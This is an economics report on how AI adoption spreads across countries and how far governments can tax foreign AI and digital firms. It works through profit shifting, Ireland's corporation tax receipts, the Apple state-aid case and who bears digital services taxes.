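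AI use is becoming less concentrated in a growing number of countries. The concentration index fell in 32 of 108 countries between August and November 2025, and in 53 of 110 over the next three months. It fell faster where English is an official language. Fan and Nguyen suggest that models contain more information about the laws, textbooks and business documents of those countries, which makes them useful in more jobs. That is plausible, but their regression explains only about 14% of the variation in how the index changed.

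The $2.7 trillion figure is probably much too high. If it were right, it would strongly support the rival view, because the whole generative AI industry was earning less than $200 billion a year by mid-2026, and users would be saving time worth more than thirteen times what they paid. But the time savings were estimated by Claude, which put answering a customer's question at 21 minutes without AI and 3.4 minutes with it. In an experiment that Fan and Nguyen cite, an AI assistant raised productivity in a real call centre by only 15%. That assistant was an older system that helped staff rather than replacing them, but the gap between the two results is still very large.

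The method also treats every work-related conversation as if someone would otherwise have been paid to do the task. A student's request for help with coursework would apparently count as two and a half hours of a teacher's paid time. Fan and Nguyen also cite a survey of firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, in which most firms reported no measurable effect on productivity so far.

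Using data from one supplier causes further problems. China is missing because Anthropic does not operate there. The data cover conversations on Claude's website but not the software that businesses connect directly to Anthropic's models. An unusually high share of Claude's users have been programmers. Each sample that identifies countries covers only about a week.

A privacy rule may distort the results for small countries too. Anthropic withholds tasks that appear in only a few conversations in a country. In a country with few users, this may leave only the most common tasks, such as programming, which would push the concentration index towards 1. In 20 of the 81 countries with data from all three samples, every remaining conversation belonged to a single occupational group. The rule would also understate total gains in countries with few users. It seems unlikely to explain the whole gap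 between 4.2% and 0.1% of GDP, but it makes the precise ratio unreliable.

### Adoption by country

Microsoft publishes the widest comparison of how many people use AI. It estimates the share of the working-age population that uses AI in 147 economies, and these shares correlate strongly with GDP. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which adjusts anonymous data from Microsoft's own systems for differences in device access and mobile use.

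| Period | Global North | Global South | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 15.1% |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 16.3% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 17.8% |

The gap between North and South grew from 9.8 to 12.1 percentage points, but the ratio between them stayed at around 1.8 to 1. The South is therefore growing almost as fast, from a lower base.

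A country can own the leading AI firms and still use AI less than others do. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2026 Q1* (2026) ranks the United Arab Emirates first, with 70.1% adoption, and the United States 21st, with 31.3%. Singapore, Norway, Ireland and France were above 40% in Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2025 H2* (2026). South Africa reached 23.1% in early 2026 and ranked 46th, according to IT-Online. American adoption has since stalled, judging by MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026), which covers the September edition.

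These shares count anyone who used an AI product during the period, so someone who tried a chatbot once counts the same as someone who works with it all day. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) adds that the estimates are less certain for Russia, Iran and parts of China, where Microsoft has less data.

### What holds poor countries back

Using AI requires electricity, an internet connection and a device. Nearly four billion people lack some or all of these, according to Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*. About two billion are offline (Bika, 2026, *2bn still offline as AI era takes off*), and poorer countries are falling further behind in access to advanced networks.

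Language is a separate barrier. Microsoft finds that AI adoption is lower than income and internet access would predict in Malawi and Laos, where most people speak languages that rarely appear in the text used to train models. Even a chatbot that can converse in Chichewa may have little information about Malawian land law.

Even people who have a good internet connection and speak a language that AI handles well may have little work it can do. Cerutti and colleagues cite an estimate that up to 60% of jobs in advanced economies are highly exposed to AI, compared with 42% in emerging economies and 26% in low-income countries. A farmer can ask a chatbot about a crop disease, but most of the farmer's work is still physical. Low exposure also limits the harm from AI, because it protects jobs.

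These obstacles compound one another. The IMF model multiplies exposure by preparedness, and low-income countries score 0.35 for preparedness, against 0.77 for the United States. A country with half another's exposure and half its preparedness would get a quarter of the initial productivity gain. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* also lists weak data, skills, management and institutions as obstacles. It recommends "small AI", meaning cheap tools for particular tasks that work in local languages. This seems sensible for countries that can't afford to build leading models, though users would still need a phone and a signal.

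### Cheap and open-weight models

The price of AI has fallen fast. Filippucci and colleagues cite an estimate that AI of a given quality became about 80% cheaper in two years. *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026), an IMF note on a workshop of economists and AI experts, reports a fall of more than 99% for certain models. Open-weight models, which are free to download and often Chinese, also put downward pressure on prices.

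Suppose an AI system that checks documents is worth $1 million a year to a bank in Peru. An American laboratory charges the bank $400,000 a year for the system and spends $100,000 to run it, so the bank gains $600,000 and the laboratory makes $300,000. A Chinese developer then releases an open-weight model that does the job equally well, and a cloud company in Lima offers it for $120,000. If the bank switches, its gain rises to $880,000. The American laboratory loses its $300,000 profit, and the Chinese developer earns nothing.

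The switch to cheap AI also helps Peru's government by moving income from the American laboratory, which it had little right to tax, to the bank, which it can tax under ordinary rules. At a rate of 30%, the bank's extra $280,000 of profit would bring in $84,000. If competition forces the bank to cut its fees instead, its customers benefit and the government collects less.

Part of the $120,000 still pays for chips, so a free model doesn't remove the rents that Nvidia and the memory makers earn. The saving also lasts only as long as someone keeps giving away models nearly as good as the best. Chinese firms earn little from doing so and might stop. Customers whose tasks need the very best model have no cheap alternative, which probably matters more for drug research than for checking documents.

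### Countries that export services

The Philippines, India and several other countries earn money by answering phones, processing claims and writing software for foreign clients. They might gain from AI at first. In the call-centre experiment, the least experienced workers improved most, so AI could help new exporters catch up with established ones. But clients could also use AI instead of buying the service.

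Suppose an American bank pays a contractor in Manila $10 million a year to answer a million calls. The bank then buys an AI system that handles 600,000 of the calls for $1 each. The contractor's revenue falls to $4 million, the AI supplier receives $600,000 and the bank saves $5.4 million. The Philippines loses $6 million of exports and gets none of the gain unless some of the bank's savings reach Filipinos.

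The OECD and Harvard model largely leaves out this case. When AI makes a service cheaper in the model, foreign customers buy more of it from the countries that adopted AI. India does well in the model partly because of these extra sales, since the industries most exposed to AI supply nearly 30% of its exports. Filippucci and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out multinational companies bringing customer service home. Participants in the IMF workshop expected rapid AI adoption to move manufacturing back to advanced economies and concentrate services in a few digital hubs.

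The World Trade Organization (WTO) expects AI to add 12–13% to world GDP by 2040, with service workers in developing countries facing the greatest disruption, according to a summary of its report in Entrepreneur India's *AI and the Global Economy* (2025). Like the workshop's conclusions, this is a forecast, and the losses will depend on how many calls and claims clients are willing to leave entirely to a machine.

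### What the estimates leave out

None of the three main studies subtracts what users pay for AI. In the two models, AI raises productivity at no cost to users, and Fan and Nguyen count the time saved but not the subscription fee. Filippucci and colleagues defend the omission by arguing that competition should keep prices low and so pass most of the gain to users. They add that this may not happen if a few suppliers gain lasting market power.

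The omission matters little at today's prices because the generative AI industry's revenue is less than 0.2% of world GDP, while the gains in the IMF model range from 1.3% to nearly 4%. But AI firms' share prices reflect an expectation that revenue will grow enormously. If low-income countries came to pay foreign suppliers 1% of their GDP, they would pay more than the 0.9% they gain in the low scenario. A later section covers a simulation of an economy where foreigners own the AI and receive its rent.

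The estimates are also based on fairly modest technology. Filippucci and colleagues measure exposure by what language models could do in 2023, and even their central scenario adds only software built on top of those models. AI has improved greatly since then, so the gains could be much larger than 0.95 points a year, although adoption may still be slow because firms have to reorganise.

Barhoumi and colleagues report that the workshop's participants expected output to grow faster everywhere if AI could do a wide range of mental and physical work by the early 2030s, with the United States and other advanced economies taking a disproportionate share. They also expected widespread job losses and a shift of income from workers to the owners of capital. These are experts' judgements rather than results from a model, but they are consistent with economic reasoning. An accountant who uses AI as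 an aid keeps most of the income from the work, but if AI replaces the accountant, that income is divided between the employer, the employer's customers and the AI supplier.

### Gaining income while losing share or tax revenue

A country can gain from AI while its share of the world economy shrinks. In the IMF's high scenario, low-income countries produce 2.7% more than they would without AI, but their share of world GDP falls from 1.50% to about 1.48% because other regions grow more. Their people are still better off. A smaller share matters mainly because it weakens a country's bargaining power and makes it harder to afford goods whose prices depend on what richer buyers can pay, such as advanced chips.

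A shrinking tax base is a more immediate problem. Most governments tax wages more reliably than profits, and the workshop's participants expected AI to reduce the revenue from taxing wages. That revenue can fall even when the country as a whole gains.

Suppose a Portuguese insurer pays its claims staff $10 million a year and replaces them with a foreign AI service that costs $4 million. The insurer's profit rises by $6 million. The staff find other jobs that pay $6 million in total, so they lose $4 million, and Portugal's income rises by $2 million. If the government taxes profits at 20% and wages at 35%, it collects $1.2 million more from the insurer and $1.4 million less from the workers, so its revenue falls by $200,000 even though the country's income has risen.

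## How competition between countries limits taxation

A government that loses wage tax when software replaces staff could collect more from profits instead, but only if the profits stay in the country after the tax goes up. Tax competition occurs when governments cut taxes or grant exemptions to attract business that could go elsewhere. It is the usual argument that a small country can't tax foreign AI firms, but the argument is much stronger for some taxes than for others.

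### What countries compete for

Countries compete for real investment, such as a factory or a data centre, which brings construction work and some jobs. They also compete for booked profit, which may bring neither. Keen and Konrad note in *The theory of international tax competition and coordination* that early research dealt mainly with productive capital, and that the shifting of paper profits raises separate issues.

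Besides charging licence fees, a multinational can move profit on paper by having its German subsidiary, for example, borrow from its Bermudan one at a high interest rate. It can also transfer an algorithm to a low-tax subsidiary, without moving the engineers who wrote it, and have that subsidiary collect the licence fees from all the others.

Countries' competition for intellectual property overlaps with their competition for headquarters, which can lead a firm to change its home country. The American medical device maker Medtronic became an Irish company in 2015 by buying a smaller firm registered in Dublin, though it kept its operational headquarters in Minnesota.

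The average corporate tax rate worldwide fell from 49% in 1985 to 24% in 2018, partly because of tax competition, according to WID.world's *The Missing Profits of Nations* (2020). Governments lost less revenue than this suggests because profits grew. Gidron, Wier and Zucman, in *Global profit shifting, 1975–2023*, find that corporate profits rose from 14% to 20% of world income over that period, while corporate tax revenue stayed roughly constant as a share of income.

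### Why small countries cut their rates

Suppose companies make $200 billion of profit in a large country and $10 billion in a small one, and both governments tax it at 25%. The small country then cuts its rate to 12.5%, and multinationals move $20 billion of profit there from the large country.

| | Small country's revenue | Large country's revenue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge 25% | $2.5 billion | $50 billion | $52.5 billion |
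| Only the small country charges 12.5% | $3.75 billion | $45 billion | $48.75 billion |
| Both charge 12.5% | $1.25 billion | $25 billion | $26.25 billion |

The small country gives up $1.25 billion on the profits it already had and collects $2.5 billion on the profits it attracts. The large country loses $5 billion, four times the small country's net gain. It could win back the $20 billion of profit by matching the lower rate, but its revenue would then fall to $25 billion, so it does better to accept the loss.

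A country that halves its tax rate has to more than double its tax base to raise more revenue. If a large country's tax base is 20 times a small country's, the small country can do this by attracting just over 5% of the large country's profits, but the large country couldn't do it even by attracting all of the small country's profits. *Optimal Corporate Income Tax Policy for Large Developing Countries*, a working paper from the Indonesian tax consultancy DDTC, uses this asymmetry to explain why smaller countries set lower rates.

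The paper builds on the two-country model in *Jeux Sans Frontieres* (Kanbur and Keen, 1993). In that model, a difference in size makes tax competition more damaging for both countries. The small country would lose if both had to adopt a single rate between their existing ones, but both would gain from a minimum rate in that range. With a minimum of 15% in the example above, the small country could lose up to $5 billion of the profit it attracted and still collect at least $3.75 billion, while the large country would collect 25% of any profit that returned to it.

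The small country's advantage lasts only until another country undercuts it. If a second small country offered a 10% rate and attracted the $20 billion, the first would collect $1.25 billion, half of what it collected before it cut its rate.

Some small countries may not need low taxes to attract foreign capital. *Are small economies doomed to be tax havens*, published by the Luxembourg government, describes a model in which a small jurisdiction attracts it with better public goods, such as education and the enforcement of property rights. This works only when the cost of moving is within a certain range. Better public goods might attract an AI laboratory that needs graduates, but probably not a company that only wants somewhere to book its profit.

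### How much profit multinationals shift

Gidron and colleagues estimate that multinationals shifted $1,038 billion to tax havens in 2023, or 34% of the profits they booked outside their home countries. The lost revenue equaled 7.6% of all corporate tax governments collected.

The economists estimate how much profit is shifted by comparing profits with wages. Foreign-owned companies in Ireland report about €6.67 of profit for every euro they pay in wages, while Irish-owned companies report about €0.50. The economists assume that without profit shifting the foreign companies would have the same ratio as the local ones. If a foreign company pays €100 million in wages and reports €667 million of profit, they expect about €50 million of profit and count the other €617 million as shifted. They then use data on royalties, interest and management fees to work out which countries the profit came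 from.

*The Missing Profits of Nations* (Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman, 2022) used the same method to estimate that multinationals shifted 36% of their foreign profits in 2015. The small decline since then is entirely due to American firms. They shifted more than half of their foreign profits in 2018, just after the United States cut its tax rate from 35% to 21%, and 41% in 2023. For firms from other countries, the share rose from 27% to 31%.

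The main dispute over measurement concerns double counting. When one subsidiary owns another, some American statistics can record the same profit twice, once for the company that earned it and again for its owner. The economists Jennifer Blouin and Leslie Robinson argue that estimates using those statistics are far too high. Gidron and colleagues reply that their own sources, national accounts and statistics on foreign-owned companies, count each profit only once. They add that unusually large payments to tax havens came to $649 billion in 2015, close to the $616 billion of excess profit they found there.

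That answers the double-counting objection well, but local firms may still be a poor benchmark. An American drug factory in Cork would surely report more profit per euro of wages than an Irish hotel chain, even if every country had the same tax rate. However, in the original study's tests, differences in capital, industry and research spending did not explain the gap. Profit shifting is therefore clearly very large, but the estimate for any one country is less certain than the total.

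Ending profit shifting wouldn't necessarily help the countries where AI customers live, since they usually have no right to tax the supplier's profit. Profit that left a tax haven would probably go to the United States.

### Ireland's corporate tax revenue

Gidron and colleagues estimate that Ireland received $184 billion in shifted profit in 2023, more than any other country, followed by the Netherlands with $164 billion and Singapore with $132 billion. Ireland's government collected €32.9 billion in corporation tax in 2025, excluding back tax from Apple, according to the Revenue Commissioners' *Corporation Tax* (2026). That is about €6,000 per resident and 31% of the €105.7 billion in total tax revenue reported in the Government of Ireland's *Tax revenues robust in 2025 and sustained investment in public services*. Foreign-owned multinationals paid 87% of the corporation tax.

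Cronin (2026), in *More concentration, more risk*, an analysis for the country's budget watchdog, estimates that three groups paid 46% of Ireland's corporation tax in 2024 and two of them, both technology companies, paid almost 40%. These estimates are rough because the subsidiaries' accounts are not public. The Irish Times' *US firms Apple, Microsoft and Eli Lilly paid almost 50% of State’s* (2026) names the three groups in its headline.

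Corporation tax receipts were still rising in late 2026, reaching €10.8 billion in November, up from €10 billion a year earlier. Strong technology earnings and the new 15% minimum rate for large groups contributed to the increase (The Irish Times, *Corporate tax surges to €10.8bn as new top-up rate feeds through*, 2026). However, figures for a single month can be misleading. September's receipts jumped to €4.9 billion because multinationals paid early (McNally, *Corporation tax receipts jump to €4.9bn in September as multinationals pay early*, 2026).

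Ireland is therefore a smaller economy that taxes American technology firms very successfully. But it can tax them because they book profit there, and much of that profit comes from sales in other countries. Other small countries can't all do the same, because there is only so much profit to attract.

The Apple case shows how little tax Ireland was once willing to collect from a multinational. In tax rulings in 1991 and 2007, the Irish authorities approved how two Apple companies calculated their taxable profits. Both companies were incorporated in Ireland but not tax resident there, and they held licences to use Apple's intellectual property. The rulings left the profits from those licences untaxed in Ireland, essentially because the companies' head offices were outside the country. According to Euronews (2024), Apple's tax rate was as low as 0.005%, or €50 on €1 million of profit.

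In 2016, the European Commission decided that the rulings were unlawful state aid, meaning that they gave one firm a selective advantage, and ordered Ireland to recover an estimated €13 billion. A lower EU court annulled the decision in 2020, but the EU's highest court upheld it in September 2024. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Tax rulings* (2024), the licence profits belonged to the companies' Irish branches, and those branches should be compared with the same companies' head offices, not with Apple's US parent company.

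Ireland had fought alongside Apple for eight years against the European Commission's order to collect €13bn in tax from the company. Its government argued that the Commission had overstepped its powers by dictating tax law and imposing taxes retrospectively, according to The Independent's *Ireland ‘will respect’ ruling to claim 13bn euro from Apple*. The recovered tax went to Ireland, not to the countries where people had bought the iPhones. The judgment also let Ireland charge a low tax rate, as long as the rate was available to every company.

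Ireland defends tax competition as fair to small countries. Paschal Donohoe, then the finance minister, called tax policy "a legitimate lever to compensate for advantages of scale, location, resources" in his 2021 *Speech by Minister for Finance, Paschal Donohoe TD, to Virtual Seminar*. Large countries do have such advantages, but the argument is less convincing for booked profit than for factories, because booking profit in a country doesn't require a harbour or a large home market. Self-interest is enough to explain Ireland's position, including its opposition to an EU levy on digital firms. Donohoe expected the international tax agreement then under negotiation to cost Ireland about 20% of its corporate tax revenue.

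The Irish government is also worried about the dependence on a few firms. Its finance department warned against committing to permanent spending based on these receipts, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Ireland Warns of Offshoring Risks to Corporate Tax Receipts* (2025). Cronin adds that the technology companies are investing heavily in AI and that it is unclear whether the expected profits will come.

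OpenAI and Anthropic could copy the older technology firms and shift their profits to tax havens, as an opinion article in DT Next argues, but they have less reason to do so. The US rate of about 14% on qualifying export income is slightly below the minimum that Ireland charges large groups. Moving valuable intellectual property out of the United States also normally triggers American tax, so it is cheapest while a company is young. It is probably too late for Anthropic, which is valued at $1.5 trillion. OpenAI's Irish subsidiary earns only a margin on its costs, which is consistent with this weaker incentive.

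### Tax breaks for data centres

A data centre is hard to move once it is built, but its owner can first choose among many countries. In its February 2026 budget, India's government proposed a tax holiday until 2047 for foreign cloud companies that serve customers around the world from data centres in India. Servers can count as a permanent establishment, or taxable presence, so without the holiday India might claim tax on part of a foreign company's worldwide sales. The companies would have to serve Indian customers through an Indian reseller, which India can tax as usual.

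India would still tax the company that runs the data centre. If that company belongs to the same group as the cloud company, the budget lets it report a profit of 15% of its costs. On costs of $1 billion a year, the profit would be $150 million and the tax, at about 25%, would be $38 million. If India could otherwise have taxed $200 million of the cloud company's own profit at 35%, the holiday would cost it $70 million a year, nearly twice what it collects. But if the data centre would otherwise have been built in Malaysia, India would give up nothing and gain $38 million a year.

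The American state of Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres, exempts their equipment from sales tax, saving the industry $928 million in the 2023 financial year. The state legislature's auditors estimated in 2024 that Virginia recovers about 48 cents in revenue for every dollar it gives up. A typical data centre there employs about 50 people once it is running, compared with up to 1,500 at the height of construction. Some counties do much better than the state because they tax the equipment every year, and Loudoun County gets almost a third of its revenue from data centres.

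A poorer country that offered similar terms would probably benefit less than Virginia, since it would import more of the equipment and expertise. Competition makes this worse, because if India, Malaysia and the Gulf states all offer tax exemptions, the data centres may end up where they would have gone anyway, and their owners keep the money they would have paid in tax.

### Taxing sales to local customers

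AI firms can move servers, staff and patents between countries, but not their customers. If Portugal raises its tax on company profits, an AI firm can shrink its Lisbon office and report less profit in Portugal. A tax on the firm's sales to people in Portugal would still apply if the firm closed that office. VAT already works this way, and a government could use the same principle for a tax meant to fall on the supplier.

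In the earlier $1 billion example, a $60 million tax on sales would still leave the supplier with $240 million of profit, which it would lose if it withdrew. Even a laboratory that makes an overall loss has reason to stay, because by leaving it would give up revenue from the country and save only the cost of serving customers there. At OpenAI's gross margin of 39%, a 5% tax on revenue would leave 34 cents of every dollar earned to help pay for research.

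The supplier could raise its prices instead, so that local customers bear some of the tax. Some customers can also avoid the tax. A multinational bank, for example, could buy its AI licences through an office in another country.

A firm may withdraw a service rather than pay, as Canada found in 2023, although that dispute was over payments to news publishers, not a tax. A new law required Google and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to pay for news on their services. Meta removed news from both platforms in Canada that August and was still blocking it two years later. Google also threatened to remove news but agreed in November to pay C$100 million a year, well below the C$172 million officials had estimated. The two firms presumably responded differently because news mattered more to a search engine than to a social network.

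In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar threat, saying that the company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the planned AI Act. Two days later, he said it had no plans to leave.

A firm's threat to leave would be more credible in Malawi than in rich markets like Canada and the EU. The firm would lose little revenue in Malawi, and it might accept the loss to discourage larger countries from copying the tax. But open-weight models limit the harm from a withdrawal, because local companies could run one if an American supplier left. American tariffs are probably a bigger deterrent to a modest tax on sales than the threat of withdrawal.

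## Taxes on the revenue of digital firms

Britain and around 30 other countries have introduced taxes on the local sales of large digital firms over the past decade, according to the British research group TaxWatch. A digital services tax (DST) applies to a large firm's revenue, not its profit, from listed digital services supplied to users in the taxing country. A firm owes the tax even if it has no local office, so a country acting alone can collect money from foreign technology firms. But local customers seem to pay much of the tax, and most AI revenue falls outside the British and French versions.

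### How a digital services tax works

Under the *Finance Act 2020*, the British tax works in four steps:

1. The group must provide a social media service, an internet search engine or an online marketplace. An advertising business that benefits significantly from its link to one of these also counts.
2. The group must earn more than £500 million a year worldwide from these services, including more than £25 million from British users.
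3. The group works out how much of this revenue is British. A marketplace's fee generally counts if either the buyer or the seller is a British user. If people in several countries see an advertisement, the group assigns a "just and reasonable" share of the revenue to Britain.
4. The group pays 2% of its British revenue above the first £25 million.

A social network that earned £2 billion worldwide and £525 million from British users would owe £10 million.

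France taxes revenue from two main kinds of service at 3%, according to the French tax site LegiFiscal. One is running a platform that lets users deal with one another, such as a marketplace. The other is selling advertisements targeted with data about their viewers, and the tax also covers selling such data to advertisers. A firm owes the tax if it earns more than €750 million a year from these services worldwide and more than €25 million in France.

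France and Britain also locate users differently. The French tax office's guidance, BOFiP's *Taxe sur certains services fournis par les grandes entreprises du secteur numérique* (2021), counts anyone whose device is in France, which a firm can check from the device's IP address. British law counts people who are normally in the UK. An American tourist using a social network is therefore a French user in Paris but not a British user in London.

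Tax treaties mostly restrict taxes on income. Governments design digital services taxes (DSTs) as taxes on the supply of services so that the treaty rule about permanent establishments doesn't apply. Lawyers disagree about whether this always works.

### Rates and revenue

The revenue figures in the table come from *CCIA Releases Report on Cost, Status of Key Digital Services Taxes* (Wham, 2026), a press release by an American technology industry association that opposes the taxes.

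| Country | Rate | Worldwide threshold | Domestic threshold | Main services | Revenue in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 2% | £500 million | £25 million | Social media, search, marketplaces | $1.25 billion |
| France | 3% | €750 million | €25 million | Marketplaces and similar platforms, targeted advertising, user data | $875 million |
| Italy | 3% | €750 million | None since the 2025 budget | Marketplaces and similar platforms, advertising, user data | $720 million |
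| Spain | 3% | €750 million | €3 million | Marketplaces and similar platforms, advertising | $463 million |
| Austria | 5% | €750 million | €25 million | Online advertising only | $155 million |

The five taxes raised about $3.5 billion, roughly a tenth of what Ireland alone collects in corporation tax. Britain's tax raised £944 million in the 2025–26 financial year (Bloomberg Law, *Tech Companies Pay £944 Million in UK Digital Services Taxes*, 2026), or 0.1% of the £966.4 billion in total tax revenue reported by the law firm Pinsent Masons. *Navigating the Amazon* (Langenmayr and Muddasani, 2025) also puts the share at roughly 0.1% across Britain, France, Italy and Spain in 2022.

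But the revenue is growing fast. According to the UK government's *Digital Services Tax Review Report* (2025), British receipts were only £380 million in 2021–22, though that was almost 40% more than officials had forecast.

The British government said in November 2025 that it would keep its tax on digital firms' revenue until an international agreement replaced it. In France, an amendment to the 2026 budget in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, proposed doubling the rate to 6%. In November 2026 the French tax was still comparable to a proposed 3% EU levy, according to *Taxe numérique européenne à 3%* (Guyot, 2026). Wham's July 2026 release treats the Italian, Spanish and Austrian taxes as still in force too.

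Turkey's tax started at a much higher rate of 7.5%, and the industry association still tracks it. Governments outside the OECD usually charge 1.5% or 2% but tax more firms. Kenya, Tanzania, Nepal and India have adopted such taxes, though India has since dropped its own.

### How a tax on revenue compares with a tax on profit

A 3% tax on all the revenue in the earlier $1 billion example would raise $30 million, however much profit the firm made. If the firm can't raise its prices, the burden on it depends on its profit margin.

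| Profit margin | Profit before the tax | Tax | Tax as a share of profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $300 million | $30 million | 10% |
| 10% | $100 million | $30 million | 30% |
| 5% | $50 million | $30 million | 60% |
| –10% | Loss of $100 million | $30 million | Loss grows to $130 million |

A digital services tax (DST) takes a share of profit equal to the tax rate divided by the firm's profit margin. At a 30% margin, a 3% DST takes 10% of profit, half as much as the 20% profit tax that the country had no right to charge. At a 5% margin, it takes 60%, three times as much as the profit tax would. A loss-making AI laboratory would have to pay the DST out of its investors' money.

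Economists dislike turnover taxes mainly because they take the most, relative to profit, from firms that are new, struggling or in low-margin businesses, which are the firms least likely to earn rent. Britain reduces the problem with an alternative calculation for services with an operating margin below 2.5%. This also helps loss-making services, according to *DST01200*, a page in the manual of HMRC, the British tax authority. Firms can usually also deduct the DST from their profit for British corporation tax, but this is of little use to those that report hardly any profit in Britain.

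Turnover taxes can also pile up along a supply chain. Suppose a shop in Lyon sells a €100 lamp through an online marketplace, pays the marketplace €15 and spends €10 on search advertising. At 3%, the government collects €0.45 from the marketplace and €0.30 from the search engine. If the marketplace also spent €5 of its fee on search advertising to attract the buyer, the government collects another €0.15, although it has already taxed the whole fee. Businesses can't reclaim the DST on their purchases as they can with VAT. The Tax Foundation finds that most of the internet services between a French seller and buyer fall within the tax.

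A DST can also favour one way of doing business over another. Amazon pays the tax on the fees it charges other sellers but not on goods it sells itself, which puts independent sellers at a disadvantage. A DST may also affect trade. *The potential impact of fiscal rule changes on digital products trade* (2026) cites a finding by Hebous and colleagues that countries import fewer digital services relative to other services after adopting a DST.

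Governments use the tax anyway because revenue is much easier to find than profit. A group can reduce its French profit by paying licence fees to a subsidiary in Bermuda, but this doesn't change how much French advertisers paid it. The British tax cost only £6.3 million to set up, and the authorities have found no avoidance or fraud. Lacey (2026), writing for a campaign group that supports the tax, adds in *The UK tax that makes President Trump furious* that many of the firms pay more in digital services tax than in British corporation tax. European governments also hoped the taxes would push the United States towards an international agreement.

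A government can tax a firm's revenue without knowing its costs. That simplicity is a considerable advantage in a rough tax on large and very profitable firms. The case for taxing revenue is weaker for AI laboratories, at least while they make losses.

### Who pays after the tax arrives

The firms announced that they would pass on much of the cost. Amazon said it would raise seller fees on its French site by 3% from October 2019, according to Tax Notes' *Amazon Hikes Seller Fees in Wake of French Digital Tax* (2019). A €15 fee then rises by €0.45 to €15.45, and the tax on it is €0.46, so the increase covers nearly all of the tax. Amazon raised its British fees by 2% in September 2020.

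Google adds surcharges to its advertising bills, according to its *About jurisdiction-specific surcharges*. The surcharge equals the tax rate in Britain (2%), Spain (3%) and Austria (5%), but is below the tax rate in France, where the surcharge is 2%, and Italy, where it is 2.5%. Apple passed the taxes on through the prices of apps and in-app purchases, according to Michel's *Foreign Digital Services Taxes Are Bad, but the Alternatives Are Worse*. Facebook initially decided not to pass the British tax on to advertisers.

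Amazon might have raised its fees even without the tax, so an announcement doesn't prove that the tax changed what anyone paid. To test this, Langenmayr and Muddasani compare the fees Amazon charged for storing and delivering other sellers' goods in France, Italy, Spain, Britain and Germany from December 2017 to February 2022. Germany had no DST, so its fees indicate what would have happened without one.

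On average, fees rose by about half the tax rate, but the results vary by country and statistical method. The method that estimates each country separately shows increases of 2.5% in France and 2.4% in Spain, close to the 3% tax, and 6.8% in Britain, where the tax was 2%. Italy's 1.6% increase could have been due to chance. In a later version of the paper, Langenmayr and Muddasani (2026) conclude that fees rose by roughly the amount of the tax in most countries.

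The economists tested whether shoppers paid more by comparing the prices of identical products on Amazon in the year before and the year after each tax began. Amazon owed no tax when it sold these products itself, but the fees it charged independent sellers of the same products were taxed. The independent sellers' prices rose relative to Amazon's by 2.2% in France, 2.6% in Spain, 1.7% in Britain and 0.8% in Italy.

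Those increases are surprisingly large. On a typical British item costing about £13, Amazon owed roughly 9 pence in tax, but the price before VAT rose by 12 to 25 pence. Langenmayr and Muddasani suggest that sellers rounded prices up or that Amazon increased other fees that the researchers couldn't observe. The pandemic may also have contributed, since the British tax began in April 2020 and independent sellers may have had more trouble getting supplies than Amazon did.

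Evidence from book prices makes it more likely that the tax caused at least part of the price increase. French and Spanish law limits discounts on new books, so sellers there can't easily change their prices, and the economists found no increase for books in those countries. In Britain, which has no such limits, book prices rose about as much as other prices.

Other evidence suggests that sellers bear more of the cost. Tsai (2021), in *Incidence of Platform Fees*, studied two earlier increases in Amazon's fees that were unrelated to a DST and found that only about 45% of the cost reached consumers. Both studies imply that Amazon bears little of a tax it can add to its fees, but they differ on how shoppers and sellers split the rest.

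If local shoppers and businesses pay the whole tax, the country is taxing its own residents, much as it does with VAT, and gains none of the foreign firm's rent. The money may still be useful, but a government could raise it with fewer distortions through VAT.

### Whether a DST can reach rent

Supporters reply that a DST can fall on rent, and that the firm then has no reason to raise its prices. According to *Digital Services Taxes and Their Incidence*, the tax law professor Wei Cui argues that a DST is best understood as a tax on rent from a particular location. A social network can't move its French users to Ireland, so France can tax the extra profit from having them.

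The argument works best for services that cost almost nothing to supply to one more customer. Suppose a platform sells advertising slots that cost it nothing to provide:

| Price per slot | Slots sold | Revenue | Revenue after a 3% tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| $9 | 108 | $972 | $943 |
| $10 | 100 | $1,000 | $970 |
| $11 | 85 | $935 | $907 |

The platform earns the most at $10 with or without the tax, so it does best to keep that price and pay the $30 itself. Amazon's storage and delivery fees are different because each parcel costs money to store and deliver. When a firm has costs like these, a tax on revenue makes its least profitable sales not worth making, so it raises its price.

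Google's surcharges may be consistent with the argument, because Google sells much of its advertising by auction. An advertiser willing to pay €1.00 for a click can bid 98 cents once Google adds 2%, which keeps the total cost about the same. Google's revenue before the surcharge then falls, so Google bears the tax even though the surcharge appears on the advertiser's bill. Not every advertiser will adjust its bids so carefully. There is also some evidence against the rent view, since Lassmann and colleagues, cited by Langenmayr and Muddasani, found that higher corporate tax burdens led to higher advertising prices on Facebook.

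AI services lie somewhere between advertising and parcels. At OpenAI's gross margin of 39% in early 2026, a $20 subscription costs about $12.20 to serve. A 3% tax on revenue would take 60 cents. A standard textbook model assumes that the firm has no close rivals and that demand falls in a straight line as the price rises. In that model, the firm would raise its price by about 19 cents and absorb the other 40 or so. If competition had instead made the $20 price equal to cost, the firm would have to pass on the whole tax, raising the price by about 62 cents.

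A digital services tax falls more on the foreign firm when that firm earns economic rent and more on local customers when it doesn't. Michel, a critic of these taxes, also thinks firms and customers share the cost, but concludes that domestic consumers bear most of it. That conclusion fits the Amazon evidence but is a weaker guide to services with very low running costs, which economists have studied less.

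### The charge of discrimination

The United States has long argued that digital services taxes (DSTs) unfairly target American companies. In January 2021 it determined that the British tax was unreasonable or discriminatory, according to the industry association CCIA (2026). The United States makes the same complaint about the EU's proposed levy, according to Boursorama's *Taxe numérique* (2026).

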